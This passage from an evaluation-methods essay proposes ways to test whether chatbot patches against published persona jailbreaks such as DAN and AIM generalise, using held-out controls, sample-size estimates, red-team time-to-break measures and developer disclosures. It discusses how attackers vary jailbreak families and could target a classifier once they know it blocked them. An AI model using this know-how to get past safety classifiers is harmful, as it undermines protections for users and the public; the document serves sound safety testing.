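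The calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without a patch aimed at the published jailbreaks, their success rate would have fallen by the same amount as that of the unpublished ones. The assumption would fail if, for example, the published jailbreaks all exploited a quirk of the old model that an unrelated update removed. If two earlier snapshots are available from before the jailbreaks became public, testers can run both groups on those as well. The success rates of the two groups should change by about the same amount between those snapshots, and a large difference would suggest that the assumption may not hold.

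Similar starting success rates also matter. If the unpublished jailbreaks had worked only 10% of the time on the old snapshot, their success rate couldn't have fallen by 60 points whatever the developer did, and the developer would have seemed to target the published ones.

The fall of 0.15 is harder to interpret than the 0.45. It could come from a general gain in robustness, from an unrelated update, or from the patch for the published jailbreaks also working on similar unpublished ones. An effect that spreads to the comparison group is usually a problem in difference-in-differences, but here it is part of what we want to know, because it shows how broad the patch is.

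The other prompts help separate these possibilities. If the model also answers fewer plain harmful requests, it may have become more cautious overall. If it refuses harmless questions inside the unpublished jailbreaks, it is probably reacting to the jailbreaks' style. If neither happens, it has more likely become better at recognising harmful requests inside unfamiliar jailbreaks.

A small difference between the groups doesn't prove general robustness either. If all the unpublished prompts were rewordings of DAN, a patch that covered every version of DAN would lower both groups' success rates equally. The difference would be close to zero even if AIM still worked as well as before. Testers therefore need a separate result for each level.

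The result shows how specific the change is, but not where the developer made it. To learn where, testers would need to run the model without its classifiers or get an explanation from the developer.

### How many jailbreaks would it take?

With the success rates in the example, about 30 prompts in each group on each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the 0.45 difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting the 0.15 fall among the unpublished jailbreaks with the same reliability would take about 170 independent prompts per version. With 30, the chance of detecting it is about 22%. A test with 30 prompts per group could therefore show that a patch targeted published jailbreaks, but it would probably miss a real improvement against unpublished ones.

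These figures assume one attempt per prompt and different prompts for each version. Running the same prompts on both versions reduces the number needed, because prompts that work on one often work on the other. With a correlation of 0.3 between the results, about 117 prompts would be enough to detect the 0.15 fall. Repeated attempts also help by making each prompt's measured success rate more precise, but they can't show how the model responds to untested prompts.

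Testers would struggle to find 170 independent persona jailbreaks, because most belong to a few families. A change that blocks one version of DAN is likely to block others, so 100 versions provide much less information than 100 unrelated prompts. Suppose testers collect 170 prompts from 17 families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides 170 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 31 independent prompts. Shen and colleagues sorted their whole 2023 collection into only 131 groups, and many of the prompts weren't persona jailbreaks, so taking one persona jailbreak from each group would leave testers well short of 170.

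Testers could write new personas, but prompts by the same few people would probably have similar wording and form families of their own. Recruiting many writers who work separately would help. Even then, a test limited to persona jailbreaks may detect only large changes.

### Problems in practice

Every control that testers send to a commercial chatbot reaches the company, which may save it and train on it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its chatbot and classifiers every 24 hours, training them on jailbreaks that its output classifier detects or that people post online or report for a reward. With a developer like that, an unpublished jailbreak might be a valid control for only a day.

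Testers can avoid part of this problem by waiting until the new snapshot is out before they use the controls on either version. If the snapshot's weights are fixed, the company can't have trained them on prompts it hadn't yet received. But it could still update a classifier during the test, so the testing should be quick. The next test will need new controls. A company could also promise not to train on the testers' prompts. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that makes a partial promise of this kind. It trains on its testers' prompts only through its normal patching process, so that its safeguards don't become fitted to those testers' methods.

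The two groups are also hard to match for difficulty. People share jailbreaks that worked, so published ones have already been selected for success in a way that a tester's new prompts have not. Two prompts with the same success rate on the old snapshot may work for different reasons, and an update might affect only one of them. Chang and colleagues found that success also depends partly on how well a jailbreak suits the request, so prompts matched on one set of requests may not match on another.

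Random assignment would avoid the need for matching. A tester could write 60 jailbreaks, report a random 30 to the developer, and keep the other 30 secret until the next version comes out. Apart from the reporting, the two groups would differ only by chance. Anyone else who found the secret jailbreaks could still use them, so the tester would have to use less dangerous requests and agree on a date for reporting the secret jailbreaks. The result might not hold for jailbreaks that go viral, which a developer may handle differently from privately reported ones.

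Developers also retire old snapshots, and then nobody outside the company can test them. An outside tester would have to test the old version before knowing which of its jailbreaks the developer would patch. Those results could still be useful later if the tester had saved the settings and full replies, although the two versions could no longer be tested side by side. Open models are easier to test, because anyone can keep a copy and run it without sending prompts to the developer. But the results may not apply to a commercial chatbot with different training.

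A fixed set of prompts measures how well a model resists those prompts, but attackers adapt. Han and colleagues' two training methods looked equally good until an attacker could adjust to each model. The test therefore also needs a search for prompts that work, with the same number of attempts or the same amount of time against both snapshots.

### Measuring the effort to get past a patch

In an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level, Clymer and colleagues propose a way to test patches with human attackers. They suggest that when a member of a red team (people hired to attack the system) finds a jailbreak, the developer should edit it to make several versions and give each to a different member. The developer can then see how well its patching limits what each of them achieves. This would be useful when jailbreaks are rare, because one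 discovery would provide several tests.

The proposal is meant to estimate risk, and the paper reports no trial of it, but it could also help separate narrow patches from general robustness. A patch would be narrow if it stopped the original jailbreak but most members soon got harmful answers again with small edits. It would be broader if they needed days or had to switch to another strategy. But edited versions of one jailbreak are closely related, so ten of them give much more evidence about the patch for that jailbreak than about the developer's patches in general.

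Clymer and colleagues would compare the time each attacker spends with the number of harmful requests the chatbot fulfils. In their main test, attackers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds to their total the time it would take to get a new account. This measure records the effort that forum posts leave out, and it covers the whole system, including account controls.

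UK AISI has already compared systems by how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that keeps producing accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges that a dangerous project would need. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, distinguishes this from getting a chatbot to say "something toxic" once. Requiring a universal jailbreak excludes many of the lucky or useless answers that forum users count as successes.

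The increase from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two systems, mentioned earlier, is fortyfold, but UK AISI found it only for certain categories of request. Davies also reported that it took five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer may have put most of its effort into the most dangerous subjects. If so, a patch history about harmless-sounding or mildly harmful requests could show people quickly finding new variants while the safeguards on biology held up much better.

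The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the same team had got hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the seven hours in the earlier case, but the two figures don't establish a trend, because the systems, subjects and attackers may all have differed.

Experts learn, so a team that has just broken the old snapshot will probably be faster on the new one, which makes search times weaker evidence about patches. Using separate teams or randomising the order would reduce this problem. If some experts run out of time, testers should record that they needed more than the time allowed, because leaving them out would make the system look weaker than it is.

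The time experts take to break a model would test a patch more directly if testers gave the patched jailbreak to a random half of the experts and asked the other half to start from nothing. If the patch were narrow, the first group should find a working version much sooner. If the old jailbreak gave them no advantage, the patch would have made it mostly useless to attackers, even if both groups eventually succeeded.

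### What a developer could disclose

Developers could run most of these tests more easily than outsiders, because they have the old snapshots, the training data and control over each layer. Computer security already has established ways to report flaws and fixes. The UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a project with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far they can be adapted to AI safeguards. For a patch history, the most useful disclosures would be:

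- the date of the patch, the snapshots it applies to, and when it reached each app or cloud platform
- the layer that changed, such as the weights, a classifier, the system prompt or account controls
- other changes in the same release that could have affected refusals
- whether the patch used the published prompt itself, imitations of it or only plain harmful requests
- success rates before and after the patch, with the number of attempts and the judge's definition of success
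- the same rates for held-out controls at each of the four levels
- the share of benign probes that the system refuses before and after
- how long researchers will be able to test the old snapshot

The fourth item would help most with the question of memorisation. A company could provide it without publishing its training data, by letting an outside evaluator submit a jailbreak and find out whether that prompt, or anything close to it, was in the safety data. The evaluator would need some way to check the answer, such as access to the data under a confidentiality agreement.

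Developers may worry that such details would help attackers. Dates and success rates reveal little about how to write a jailbreak, and the wording of the controls can stay secret. Naming the layer that stopped the jailbreak is more sensitive, because an attacker who knows it was a classifier can concentrate on getting past the classifier. Reporting a level at which the patch still fails is also more sensitive. A developer could give those two details to an evaluator immediately and publish them after dealing with the variants it knows about.
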